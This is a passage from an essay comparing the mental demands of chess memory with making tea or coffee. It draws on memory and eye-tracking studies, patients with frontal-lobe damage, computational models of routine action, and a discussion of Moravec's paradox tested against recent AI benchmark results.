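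The advantage on scrambled positions is small. Elo points, which players win and lose in tournament games, measure their strength. ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* puts an average club player at about 1,600 points and a grandmaster at 2,500 or more. Gobet and Simon estimated that a player with 400 more points places about five more pieces correctly on a real position and one more on a scrambled one. If that rate holds across the whole range, a 2,500-point grandmaster would recall about eleven more pieces than the club player on a real position and two more on a scrambled one.

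Those two pieces could mean that masters have slightly better general memory. Gobet and Simon prefer the explanation that a scrambled board will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and masters know more groups to look for. Their computer simulation, which learned chunks only from real games, also recalled more of the scrambled boards as it stored more chunks. They considered whether masters guess more often, but in their data masters placed slightly fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

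The same small advantage exists outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reports that experts remembered scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 comparisons, which covered programming, music and sport as well as games. The average correlation between expertise and memory was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished. For sport alone it was 0.30, but with only three studies, the true correlation could be zero.

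Experts' larger recall advantage, the one for meaningful material, has also appeared in basketball. If basketball players remember an arrangement on the court in much the way chess players remember one on a board, striking recall doesn't distinguish intellectual skills from physical ones. It may seem to only because people ask grandmasters to demonstrate it.

### Recalling a position and choosing a move

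A player who can reconstruct a position from memory may have no idea what to do in it. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions, not to win games. Over fifteen sessions, their recall improved and their chunks grew.

Robbins, Anderson and colleagues (1996), in *Working memory in chess*, compared the two activities by giving players a second task to do at the same time. They used a common model of working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information for short periods. The model has one component for silently repeating words, another for images and locations, and an executive component that directs attention. A second task that occupies one component should disturb chess only if chess requires that component.

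Stopping players from silently repeating words had no effect on their recall of positions. Recall got worse by about the same amount when they worked a keypad, which occupies visuospatial memory, or produced random letters, which occupies the executive component. When players had to choose a move in a tactical position instead, the pattern was similar, except that producing random letters hurt performance much more. Choosing a move apparently needs a good deal more deliberate control than recall does.

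A third experiment compared solving chess positions with rearranging sentences. Players pressed keys at random or called out random numbers while they worked, and chess interfered more with the key-pressing. This supports the idea that thinking about chess is partly spatial. In all three experiments, the extra tasks affected strong and weak players about equally.

It is a little surprising that the keypad disturbed recall at all, given how well masters' memory resists interference in other studies. Timing may explain the difference. A player needs attention and visuospatial memory while taking in a board, but distraction disrupts recall less once the position is in long-term memory.

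Recall and move choice draw on the same store of patterns. Gobet and Campitelli (2002), in *Intelligence and chess*, explain that masters' patterns carry information about possible moves, tactics and plans, so recognising one brings a few good candidate moves to mind. That fits de Groot's finding that masters start with better moves rather than more of them. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports a study of university students new to chess, in which recall of real positions predicted estimated ratings better than any other measure and accounted for 35 percent of the differences in those ratings. That is a strong relationship for a psychological test, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained. A player also has to compare the candidate moves and check how the opponent can respond.

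### Kasparov's tests in 1987

In December 1987 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* sent a team to Baku to test Kasparov, and published the results under the title *Genieblitze und Blackouts* ("Flashes of genius and blackouts"). By Warne's account, Kasparov recalled 117 of the 120 pieces in five positions he had seen briefly, and the testers compared his memory to a camera.

The comparison to a camera is misleading if the chunk theory is even roughly right, because a camera would do just as well with a scrambled board. Kasparov's score of 97.5 percent of the pieces is also less exceptional than it sounds, since de Groot's masters and grandmasters had typically managed 92 to 96 percent. If he rebuilt each board before seeing the next, he did about as well as we would expect of a very strong grandmaster. But his score was so close to perfect that the test couldn't show how much more he might have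 remembered.

Kasparov scored 135 on one of the intelligence tests, which the psychologist Hans Eysenck had assembled for him. That puts him in about the top 1 percent of people. On Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a non-verbal test of completing patterns, he scored 123, or about the top 6 percent. He had not practiced for either test. *Der Spiegel* cautioned that an IQ can only be a vague indication of ability, and a gap of 12 points between two different tests isn't unusual. Many thousands of people have similar scores but can't rebuild five chess positions from memory.

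One man's results can't tell us how memory and intelligence are related in general. In 1927 three psychologists, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik, tested eight of the best grandmasters of the time. Gobet and Campitelli report that the grandmasters were no better than a comparison group in general intelligence or visuospatial memory. They did better only when the material they had to remember was closely related to chess. With only eight grandmasters, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in intelligence, but its results are consistent with those from the scrambled boards.

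### Chess skill and general ability

Larger studies find that chess players score somewhat above average on mental tests. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that players scored half a standard deviation higher than non-players, equivalent to 7 or 8 IQ points. Clever people may be more likely to take up chess, so this difference doesn't show that intelligence makes people good at it.

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and at 0.25 with short-term memory. Each accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in skill. These uncorrected correlations are close to the uncorrected average of about 0.25 in Hunter's studies of mental tests and job performance. By this measure, chess is no more closely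 related to intelligence than ordinary work is. That is hard to reconcile with its reputation, although the samples differ too much for a strict comparison.

Full IQ scores correlated with chess skill at only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. This estimate rested on six results, including data from an elite group of young players in which the cleverer children were the weaker players. Without that group, the correlation rises to 0.24.

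Fluid reasoning correlated more strongly with chess skill among young players (0.32) than among adults (0.11). We would expect this from Ackerman's account of practice, since adults have usually played for longer. Burgoyne and colleagues are cautious about the difference because all the adults had official ratings, while most of the children took a chess test instead. Range restriction also lowers the correlation for the rated players, who were more alike in strength than tournament players in general. Kasparov's view that the connection is "weak at best" therefore fits rated adults fairly well, but it may be wrong about children.

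The correlation with chess skill also depended on the type of ability. It was highest for numerical ability, at 0.35, and lowest for visuospatial ability, at 0.13 overall and only 0.03 among adults, even though Robbins and colleagues had shown that players need visuospatial memory to recall positions and choose moves. A player may need a certain amount of visuospatial memory but gain little from having more, particularly if familiar patterns reduce the load on it.

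Studies that test people once can't show how ability and practice combine over the years. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and three others, 2019) reports on 90 Austrian players followed over time. Roland Grabner, a co-author, told the University of Graz that players with greater numerical intelligence seem best able to use their strengths in calculating moves, while general visuospatial thinking hardly matters. The advantage lasts into old age, but it doesn't replace practice. This fits the distinction between recalling a position and choosing a move. Chess has too many positions for anyone to memorise, so players sometimes have to calculate, and general ability probably helps more with calculation than with recognising a familiar pawn chain.

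Calculation resembles planning, and *Planning abilities and chess* (2006) tested whether players also plan better away from the board. It compared 25 players with 25 non-players on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. The chess players did better, especially on the difficult problems. But they took longer, and the two groups did not differ in fluid intelligence or working memory. The players may have learned to plan, or they may just have been more willing to think before moving, which is useful in chess.

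Even where ability and chess skill are correlated, either could influence the other. Gobet and Campitelli describe an experiment in Zaire in which researchers randomly assigned 90 teenagers to a year of chess classes or to a control class. Some tests taken beforehand, including spatial and numerical ones, predicted who would play well. But the chess group also did better than the control group on numerical and verbal tests at the end of the year.

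### How long the patterns take to learn

A master who can rebuild a position from memory almost certainly does not have an extraordinary memory for everything. The scrambled boards are the best evidence for this, and the modest correlation with short-term memory also supports it. The first half of the remark credited to Kasparov, that people are too impressed by chess recall, is reasonable in that sense.

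The feat still takes years of practice. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level requires about 10,000 hours of practice and study, spread over roughly ten years. Some grandmasters have needed more than twenty years, while Ruslan Ponomariov needed about seven. Gobet and Campitelli estimated that an expert must learn more than 100,000 patterns. Their figure comes from computer models, and nobody has counted the patterns a real player knows. If it is about right, a player would have to learn 27 new patterns every day for ten years.

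A chess master can take in a normal position in five seconds. Anyone else would need years of study to do the same, and many people who study that long never become masters. An onlooker who is impressed by how much the master must have learned is not mistaken.

When Kasparov recited a whole game at the news conference, he did more than these experiments tested, because he had to recall the moves in order. But the moves of a real game follow from one another, and he had just spent hours choosing half of them, so he had far longer than five seconds to learn the rest. We can probably infer less about his memory from the recital than the audience supposed, and nothing about how hard the moves were to find.

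## Studies of people making tea and coffee

Nearly every adult makes tea competently, so psychologists can't easily compare experts with beginners as they do in chess. Instead, some have recorded in detail how ordinary people make tea, and studied patients who can no longer make it after brain damage. Others have built computer models of the routine to find out what would produce both the competence and the errors.

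### Where people look

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) recorded three people making tea in a small university kitchen. Each wore a head-mounted camera that tracked their gaze to within about one degree, while a second camera filmed them from across the room. The participants had seen the kitchen on an earlier day, but the kettle, teapot and other objects had since been moved, so they had to search for them.

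Land and colleagues found that vision guided or checked almost every step of the routine, although many psychologists had supposed that something so familiar runs from memory and hardly needs feedback. They identified 137 object-related actions, each being everything a person did with one object before moving on to the next. On average, people looked at an object 0.56 seconds before their hand began to move towards it, and looked to the next object 0.61 seconds before the hand had finished. A typical action lasted about three seconds and took about seven fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. Fewer than 5 percent of the fixations during an action fell on anything irrelevant.

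Land and colleagues distinguished four jobs that a look could do:

- locating an object that the person will use later;
- directing the hand, or something in the hand, to the place it is about to touch;
- guiding two objects together, such as a kettle and its lid;
- checking the state of something, such as the water level.

Only about a third of the fixations clearly served one of these purposes. When one participant filled the kettle and switched it on, 32 of 80 fixations clearly did, and about 25 more seemed more loosely related to the objects.

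The half-second lead varies with the task. *Coordinating Vision and Action* reports that the timing differs between making tea and making sandwiches. In *Familiarity in natural behaviour*, Scrafton found a longer delay between eye and hand for tea, along with more looks at irrelevant objects.

### Filling the kettle

Land and colleagues divide filling a kettle into nine acts: find the kettle, lift it, remove the lid, carry it to the sink, find and turn on the tap, move the kettle under the water, turn off the tap when the kettle is full, replace the lid, and carry the kettle back. Each act took 5.4 fixations on average. A recipe covers all nine in one line, "Fill the kettle", and a tree like Pavese's diagram of coffee-making could show them as a single branch.

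One participant first had to pick out the kettle on the worktop, and he looked at it twelve times before turning to the sink. He had to remove the lid before adding water, and he did this on the way to the sink, looking back and forth between the sink and the kettle. This saved time, but he had to fit one action inside another.

Lifting the kettle involves several movements that a recipe would not mention. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, describe earlier work that divides a grasp into reaching, shaping the hand, closing it, rotating the forearm and choosing how many fingers to use. These movements overlap and must be timed precisely. The eyes contribute little to the end of a grasp. Land's participants seldom looked at their own hands, and their gaze had often moved on before the hand arrived, presumably because touch and the sense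 of limb position were enough to complete the grasp.

At the sink, the participant looked at the taps until his hand touched one. For the next ten seconds he watched the stream of water and adjusted the flow several times without looking back at the tap. When he had enough water, he had to watch continuously as he lined up the lid with the kettle.

He had taken too much water. As he was putting the lid on, someone pointed out that he was making tea for only one person. His body turned, his eyes went back to the water and his hand began to remove the lid, all within a tenth of a second of one another. The usual half-second gaps between these movements disappeared once he was deliberately correcting a mistake. In *Vision, eye movements, and natural behaviour*, Land later described the eyes, the limbs and the visual system as working under a fourth system that specifies the current task and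 plans the order of actions.

The participants weren't aware of most of this monitoring. Land and colleagues conclude that practice automates the whole control system, including its checks, not just the movements. The study is good evidence that making tea involves more than people notice, but weaker evidence about how complex the task is, because the number of looks doesn't measure complexity. Fixations lasted about 0.42 seconds in tea-making but typically last 0.2 to 0.25 seconds in reading, so someone who read a newspaper for the same four minutes would make more of them. Many of the looks may also have been simple. Comparing a water level with a target takes very little reasoning, and every step might be undemanding by Halford's measure, which counts related variables.

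Even a well-practised routine like making tea apparently uses some of the mental resources that people need for arithmetic. Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, asked people to count backwards by ones or threes while they made tea and sandwiches, much as Robbins and colleagues had given chess players a second task. The counting slowed people down and changed where they looked.

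### Making coffee after brain damage

Healthy people make mistakes in routines too. In a diary study by the psychologist James Reason, 35 people recorded slips such as putting shaving cream on a toothbrush or pouring water into a teapot with no tea in it. They averaged just under one slip each per day. Patients with *action disorganisation syndrome*, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, make similar errors far more often.

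In 1991 Myrna Schwartz and colleagues described a patient, HH, who had damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. They filmed him at 28 breakfasts and analysed how he made instant coffee from the items on his hospital tray. Cooper and Shallice report that he put oatmeal in the coffee mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each. He could still recognise the objects. On 42 other occasions he did something appropriate in the wrong place.

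Schwartz's team also counted actions that neither achieved a subgoal, such as getting milk into the mug, nor led up to the next essential step. According to Cooper and Shallice, these fell from 80 percent of HH's actions to 20 percent as he recovered. *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) puts the early share at about half. Either way, early in his recovery HH carried out many individual actions correctly without making progress on the coffee.

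Glyn Humphreys and Emer Forde described two more patients in 1998. One, HG, tended to repeat a single action, such as cutting sticky tape over and over while wrapping a gift. The other, FK, went back to steps he had already completed, such as adding milk to a cup of tea. Botvinick and Plaut report that across several studies of such patients, omitted steps made up 30 to 40 percent of errors, and errors of order, including repetitions, made up about 20 percent. In one group of 30 people with head injuries, another 10 percent came from using the wrong object or making the wrong movement with the right one.

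These errors suggest what healthy people do without noticing. To make coffee with sugar, a person has to remember whether the sugar is already in and ignore the salt beside it. If the milk carton is sealed, she has to open it before pouring. HH's breakfasts show that seeing and recognizing these objects isn't enough.

Further tests of FK help to separate the demands. *The eyes have it* compared FK's eye movements during tea-making with those of healthy volunteers and a person with Alzheimer's disease. Many aspects of FK's gaze were fairly normal, but unlike healthy people, he never glanced ahead at objects he was about to use. Forde, Humphreys and Remoundou (2004), in *Disordered knowledge of action order in action disorganization syndrome*, found that FK also knew less than healthy people about the steps in everyday tasks and had particular trouble with the order of the final steps.

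But lost knowledge can't fully explain such patients' difficulties. Morady and Humphreys, in *Multiple task demands in action disorganization syndrome*, found that two patients did better when they told the examiner what to do than when they did the task themselves. The patients also improved when the experimenters reduced the need to rely on their own plan or to watch for errors. So part of the difficulty seems to come from having to remember a plan, act on it and monitor the result at the same time. This is probably the best clinical support for calling such tasks complex, because it concerns how the parts combine as well as how many there are.

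A few cases can show that making coffee needs some capacity, but not how much of it, so they still can't establish how complex the task is. The patients also differ a good deal. HH mostly used wrong objects and places, while the more severely affected patients in the head-injury group mostly left things out. Land and colleagues note that volunteers with Alzheimer-type dementia don't lose the organisation of subgoals the way some patients with frontal injuries do.

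Long tasks also give people more chances to fail. A patient who gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, will complete a twelve-step routine without error only 54 percent of the time. The same would be true of twelve simple, unrelated steps. To rank coffee-making against chess recall, researchers would need patients who were good at both before their injuries, and versions of the two tasks with a similar number of steps.

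### Two models of a routine

Cooper and Shallice's model stores coffee-making as a hierarchy of *schemas*, plans for familiar behaviour. The schema for making instant coffee has adding sugar as a subgoal, and the schema for adding sugar has holding a spoon as a subgoal. Each schema has an activation between 0 and 1 and takes effect when its activation passes 0.6. Activation comes partly from higher schemas and partly from objects in view, and competing schemas suppress one another.

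When the schema for adding sugar from a bowl is active and the model's simulated hands are empty, the model can't yet dip or pour anything, so it selects the schema for picking something up. The spoon has the highest activation of the implements, so the model picks it up and can then dip it into the sugar. In a typical run, the model made coffee in twelve actions from a tray of thirteen objects.

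Cooper and Shallice imitated brain damage in the model by reducing the influence of higher schemas relative to that of objects in view. With a normal balance, the model made no errors. As the influence of higher schemas fell, it began to omit and repeat steps, and at very low levels it mostly picked things up and put them down again. This supports Schwartz's view that HH's plans had lost some of their control over his actions. But the damaged model hardly ever used a wrong object, which HH often did. Cooper and Shallice suggest that he may have had a second deficit, or that the rest of his breakfast interfered with making coffee. Both explanations are plausible, but the model is difficult to refute if researchers can add another deficit for each error it doesn't explain.

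Botvinick and Plaut tested whether the hierarchy was necessary. They built a recurrent network, a set of simple connected units whose previous state feeds into the next step. At each step, the network received the features of the object in view and the object in hand, and produced an action such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". None of its units represented adding sugar or making coffee. After training on several versions each of a 37-step coffee task and a 20-step tea task, it completed 300 test runs without an error.

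The network succeeded because its internal state retained information about what it had already done. Adding sugar to tea and to coffee produced very similar states, but they differed slightly at each step, enough for the network to continue with the right drink. In another test, it learned to make coffee for three customers who wanted no sugar, one spoonful or two. In a strict hierarchy, it isn't obvious whether this task needs one sugar schema or several.

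Botvinick and Plaut damaged the network by adding random noise to this internal state. A little noise produced errors like ordinary slips, mostly between subtasks. The network would add sugar twice or put cream in tea, and the second error was more common if its training had included more coffee. With more noise, its behaviour became fragmented and omissions made up a growing share of its errors, as they do in more severely affected patients. Cooper and Shallice's model reproduced neither this trend nor the return to a subtask after doing something else, because it marked each goal as done once it was complete.

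The network also has problems. At one moderate level of noise, 77 percent of its errors were omissions, about twice the usual share in patients. A single kind of damage doesn't easily explain why HG and FK repeated different things, whereas Cooper and Shallice can attribute HG's repetitions to poor competition between schemas and FK's to a failure to keep track of completed goals.

The network also made a less obvious prediction. Its states for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" are most alike in the middle of the next subtask, so a distraction there should cause more errors than one near the end of the subtask. The errors should appear later, when the person has to choose the next step. Botvinick and Bylsma tested this by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee, and the results matched the prediction.

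*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* objects that the network's training is implausible and that the network can't explain how people pursue goals. The objection about training has some merit. The network had gone through the tea task about 80,000 times before it chose every action correctly, roughly halfway through its training. A person making four cups a day would need about 55 years to do that. Botvinick and Plaut answer that the network also had to learn basic facts about objects from scratch, and that a brain may replay its memories many times. Cooper and Shallice avoid the problem only by building the schemas in by hand, so their model doesn't learn at all.

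The dispute peaked in 2006, when Cooper and Shallice published a detailed critique of the network. Botvinick and Plaut replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for fundamental theoretical issues. Cooper and Shallice titled their closing reply *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* (2006), which strongly suggests they were unpersuaded.

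Later work partly supports both models. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis on the two models, reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances and their choices depended on more than which steps usually go together. This favours a role for goals, as does the tea-maker who took the lid off as soon as he heard that he had too much water. But Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *The simulation of action disorganisation in complex activities of daily living*, had already concluded that a general disturbance of schema activation best explained patients' errors, which is closer to Botvinick and Plaut's idea of a single fault. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, then built a recurrent network that learns and has a link to deliberate control.

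### What the models leave out, and what practice removes

If Cooper and Shallice are right, a tree diagram of coffee-making describes something in the mind of the person making it, and counting its schemas, subgoals and levels would give a rough measure of the task's complexity. If Botvinick and Plaut are right, the tree may exist only in an observer's description. Their network has about 5,400 connections, judging by its layer sizes, but it uses the same connections to make both tea and coffee, so it has no separate part we could measure to find how complex tea-making is.

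In eye-movement recordings, Land and colleagues saw no pause or change in gaze when a participant finished one subgoal and began another. They wrote that "there seem to be no full stops, although there are plenty of commas". We would expect this without a hierarchy, but a hierarchy that runs smoothly might produce the same recordings.

Neither model includes most of what those recordings captured. Both are given objects that have already been identified, and both treat "pick up" as a single command. Their complexity is therefore that of a sequence of named steps, which had by far the smaller of the two bit counts for making tea. A kitchen robot would also need vision and grip, which the models don't provide.

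Practice also makes it harder to say how complex making tea is. The network needed a great deal of training, but once trained it selected each action in a single pass, based on what was in view, what was in hand and the action it had just taken. Something similar may happen in people, which would make tea fairly simple to make after practice, even though learning to make it is complex.

Even long practice helps only with the parts of a task that stay the same. Land's participants handled kettles and lids fluently in a kitchen they barely knew, but one went to the wrong fridge for milk he had found a minute earlier. He needed fourteen eye movements to find it again.

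## What machines find easy and hard

The computer models of tea-making could treat "pick up" as a single command because nobody expected them to lift anything. An engineer building a kitchen robot has to supply everything that command involves, by programming it or by giving the robot examples to learn from. If she overlooks a step that people take without noticing, the robot drops something. Machines are useful evidence about how demanding a task is mainly because such failures reveal these steps.

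*RoboCasa365* (2026), which introduces a collection of simulated kitchens for training and testing robots, describes how one control model failed at its worst tasks. When making coffee, it often put the mug in the wrong place under the machine. When using the microwave, it sometimes let go of the bowl in mid-air, just short of its destination, a mistake people rarely need to be told to avoid.

For *COFFAIL*, Mitrevski and Salunke (2026) recorded a physical robot performing the separate skills involved in making coffee, and kept the recordings of failures. Most such collections contain only successes, so they are poor material for teaching a robot to notice when something has gone wrong. People do this often, as the eye-movement recordings showed.

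### Moravec's observation and Deep Blue

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known claim based on this kind of experience in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes and disputes this claim in his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

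Moravec explained this by evolution. He thought natural selection had stored "a billion years of experience" in the sensory and motor parts of the brain, while abstract thought was "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, we are so good at perceiving and moving that we don't notice how much work they involve. Reasoning feels hard because we have not yet mastered it, though he thought it was "not all that intrinsically difficult".

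If he was right, people's own ability explains both halves of the misjudgement claim. They overrate reasoning because they do it badly and underrate perception because they do it well. The theory clearly predicts that effortless skills will be hard to reproduce in a machine. Its prediction is less definite for skills that feel hard, because a skill could be recent, effortful and complex at once.

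The standard example is Deep Blue's 3½–2½ victory over Kasparov in May 1997. The machine chose the moves, but a member of the IBM team moved the pieces for it.

This example simplifies the contrast between thinking and moving. Programmers had worked on chess for more than forty years by then, so chess was easy only in comparison with problems that were still unsolved. And a home chess computer from 1982, the Novag Robot Adversary, already moved its own pieces with a mechanical arm. It could do this because its board and pieces were always the same. An arm that could play with any chess set, on any table and in any light, would have been far harder to build. So the usual contrast between thinking and moving is partly a contrast between a closed problem, where the designers know in advance everything that can happen, and an open one.

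### Hard for which machine?

A task can be hard for one machine and easy for another, just as it can for people. Recognising objects in photographs was very hard for computers until about 2012. Performance then rose sharply, though the photographs were as complex as before, because programs could learn from examples on graphics processors, chips originally made for video games.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use in experiments to make participants work for their pay. The models scored 100 percent at adding three numbers of up to three digits, but averaged 27.2 percent at counting the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones shown as an image. Anyone who can count could do this with some patience, and a one-line program would do it perfectly given the table as text. Counting zeros is therefore trivial for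 one kind of machine and hard for another, so neither result alone shows how complex the task is.

The models' scores also varied widely around that average. The best model counted the zeros correctly 85 percent of the time. The average was even lower on small Sudoku puzzles, at 25 percent, but the best model again scored 85 percent. The experimenters also limited the length of each answer, including any reasoning, which may have cut off models that would otherwise have reached the right answer.

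A machine's success at a task is better evidence of the task's complexity than a machine's failure. If a short program does a task quickly, then the task is no more complex than that program, at least by measures based on program length. But if engineers fail to find such a program, one may still exist. For decades nobody could build a robot that tidied a room, but this was only weak evidence that tidying is complex, because the robots might have lacked fast enough processors, enough training data or a good enough hand.

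How hard a physical task is for a robot depends a good deal on its hand. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, quote a specialist who considers turning a key extremely hard for a robot, "especially without any force sensing". A person in thick gloves would struggle with the key too, and we would attribute the difficulty to the gloves rather than to the person's intelligence.

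Machine difficulty is therefore a poor basis for practical elitism, the ranking that puts motor skill on top.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested whether the pattern exists. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on the sample, and he thinks that researchers' interests have produced a very unrepresentative one. There are four possible combinations, and these are his examples:

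| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing noughts and crosses | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

Easy tasks like noughts and crosses don't interest researchers, because programmers routinely solve thousands of them every day. Serious researchers also tend to avoid tasks that look hopeless, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. Narayanan includes NP-complete problems in this second group. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, but few experts expect that one exists, so researchers work on easier, approximate versions.

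The other two combinations get nearly all the attention. Soccer is a good test of progress because people have shown it can be done, and web search is worth a lot of money because people can't do it unaided. Anyone who looks only at these two groups will conclude that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa.

This effect could be strong. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell of the table, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers discuss every task in the two mismatched cells but only ten from each of the others, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is −0.82 among the tasks they discuss.

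Some of this selection is deliberate. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes the rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents operate a computer through typed commands. The rules exclude any task that an average undergraduate could solve within a few days. Bercovich also wants task writers to show that capable models fail at their tasks in interesting ways. These criteria suit a test of the best models, but they remove most tasks that are easy for people or for AI before anyone can compare the two.

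I think Narayanan is right that the evidence for the pattern is poor, but the pattern could still be true. A fair sample of tasks may not be possible. We can invent as many trivial tasks as we like, so the share in each cell depends on how we count them.

A defender of Moravec could also fall back on a weaker claim, which Narayanan accepts, that many important tasks are easy for people and hard for machines. This is enough to show that ease for people is an unreliable guide to ease for machines, but not that tasks easier for people are generally harder for machines.

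### Doubts about the evolutionary story

Narayanan also finds Moravec's explanation dubious. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for computers, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well only in narrow domains where somebody has specified all the rules. IBM's Watson was similarly impressive in narrow demonstrations but disappointing in real settings.

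Believers in the paradox count common sense among the things that are hard for machines. Reasoning about open-ended situations requires common sense, so if they are right, reasoning in general was never easy for machines.

Narayanan suspects that Moravec went wrong by treating abstract reasoning as a separate skill. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps nothing can learn to reason without that foundation. Moravec also thought that reasoning depends on this older knowledge, but still expected reasoning to be easy for machines.

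The limits on machine reasoning may also come from a lack of feedback or knowledge rather than from biology. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. In medicine, a machine's reasoning is limited by what anyone has discovered so far about the body.

Narayanan thinks the paradox has also done practical harm. It encourages alarm about superhuman reasoning, because people generalise from chess to science and government. It also encourages false comfort about robots, because people assume progress there must be slow. The breakthrough in vision surprised people who made that assumption, although its main scientific ideas predated Moravec's book. Narayanan would rather we stopped trying to predict breakthroughs and prepared for technologies already on their way. Waymo, for example,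 tested self-driving cars on public roads for more than fifteen years before many people noticed.

Later results count against both Moravec and Narayanan. Computer vision and self-driving cars are counterexamples to Moravec's view, since both involve perception and self-driving cars also involve movement. Narayanan wrote that AI could not yet replace human experts in scientific research and called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, but AI has since made progress in mathematics. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) points to recent AI breakthroughs on long-open mathematical problems and concludes that the latest systems are about as good as highly skilled human researchers. Problems like these had clearly been hard for both people and machines.

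These breakthroughs fit one part of Narayanan's argument well, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, which gives mathematics the reliable feedback that law lacks. The breakthroughs fit less well with his suggestion that reasoning can't be learned separately from older animal abilities, since language models that write proofs have never had to find food or catch a ball. He could reply that these models learned from text written by people who have those abilities.

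### Comparing tasks one by one

A few recent studies make the kind of comparison Narayanan asked for, though none has a fair sample of all tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) gave AI agents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs. A task counted as easy for people if a skilled person would need less than 30 minutes, and hard if they would need more than two hours. It counted as easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70 percent of the available points, and hard if they averaged less than 30 percent.

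Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3 percent were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4 percent of medium tasks and 44.4 percent of easy ones. Tasks that were harder for people therefore tended to be harder for agents, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But only 11.1 percent of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents.

That last figure, 11.1 percent, is weak evidence. The published percentages fit a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, in which case 11.1 percent is just one of the nine easy tasks. The researchers had also filtered out simpler candidates, because agents had become too good at the previous version of the test. Its tasks took people about two minutes each, and the leading agents completed around 80 percent of them. Including those tasks would add plenty that are easy for both people and agents.

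The measures of difficulty also differ, since a person may find a long task tedious but be unlikely to fail it. Some failures come from the way the agents work. In one task, a pop-up window drifts across the screen. A person closes it easily, but an agent sees only occasional still images, so the button has moved by the time it clicks.

In the comparison most relevant to the complexity standard, Wang and colleagues gave small puzzles to 521 people and three AI models. They compared difficulty on a main set of 100 puzzles, 20 of each of five types. They measured difficulty by how long people took to answer correctly and how much reasoning text the models wrote before reaching a valid answer.

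Within a single type of puzzle, those that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with average correlations from 0.59 to 0.72 depending on the model. When the researchers pooled all five types, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. The reversal came mainly from two types. Making 24 out of four numbers was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while finding the shortest path through a maze was the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

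One explanation is that puzzles of the same type differ mostly in complexity, which affects people and models alike, while differences between types depend more on what each person or model is equipped to do. If so, machine performance may be a reasonable guide to which of two mazes is more complex. It would be a bad guide to whether a maze is more complex than a sum, and a worse one to how chess recall compares with making tea. There were only five types of small puzzle, though, so a different selection could have changed the pooled result.

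*CogToM* (2026) reports a similar exception in tests of how well language models understand people's minds. On most kinds of question, the models were more accurate where human experts agreed more about the answer. On the questions about perception, the experts always agreed, but the models' accuracy averaged less than 30 percent.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses Moravec's explanation to predict which jobs AI could automate. If evolution has perfected a skill, nearly everyone should be good at it, while people should differ much more in recent skills such as mathematics and coding. The index therefore uses variation between people as a proxy for how little evolution has optimised a skill. It also includes how much data on the task exists, how much of the necessary knowledge is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has a built-in advantage.

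Three language models rated about 19,000 tasks from American occupations on these factors. Based on these ratings, management, science and engineering jobs were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs were the least.

These results can't confirm the paradox, because nobody measured whether machines could do the tasks. The index correlates at 0.72 with an earlier one, but that one also relied partly on a language model's ratings.

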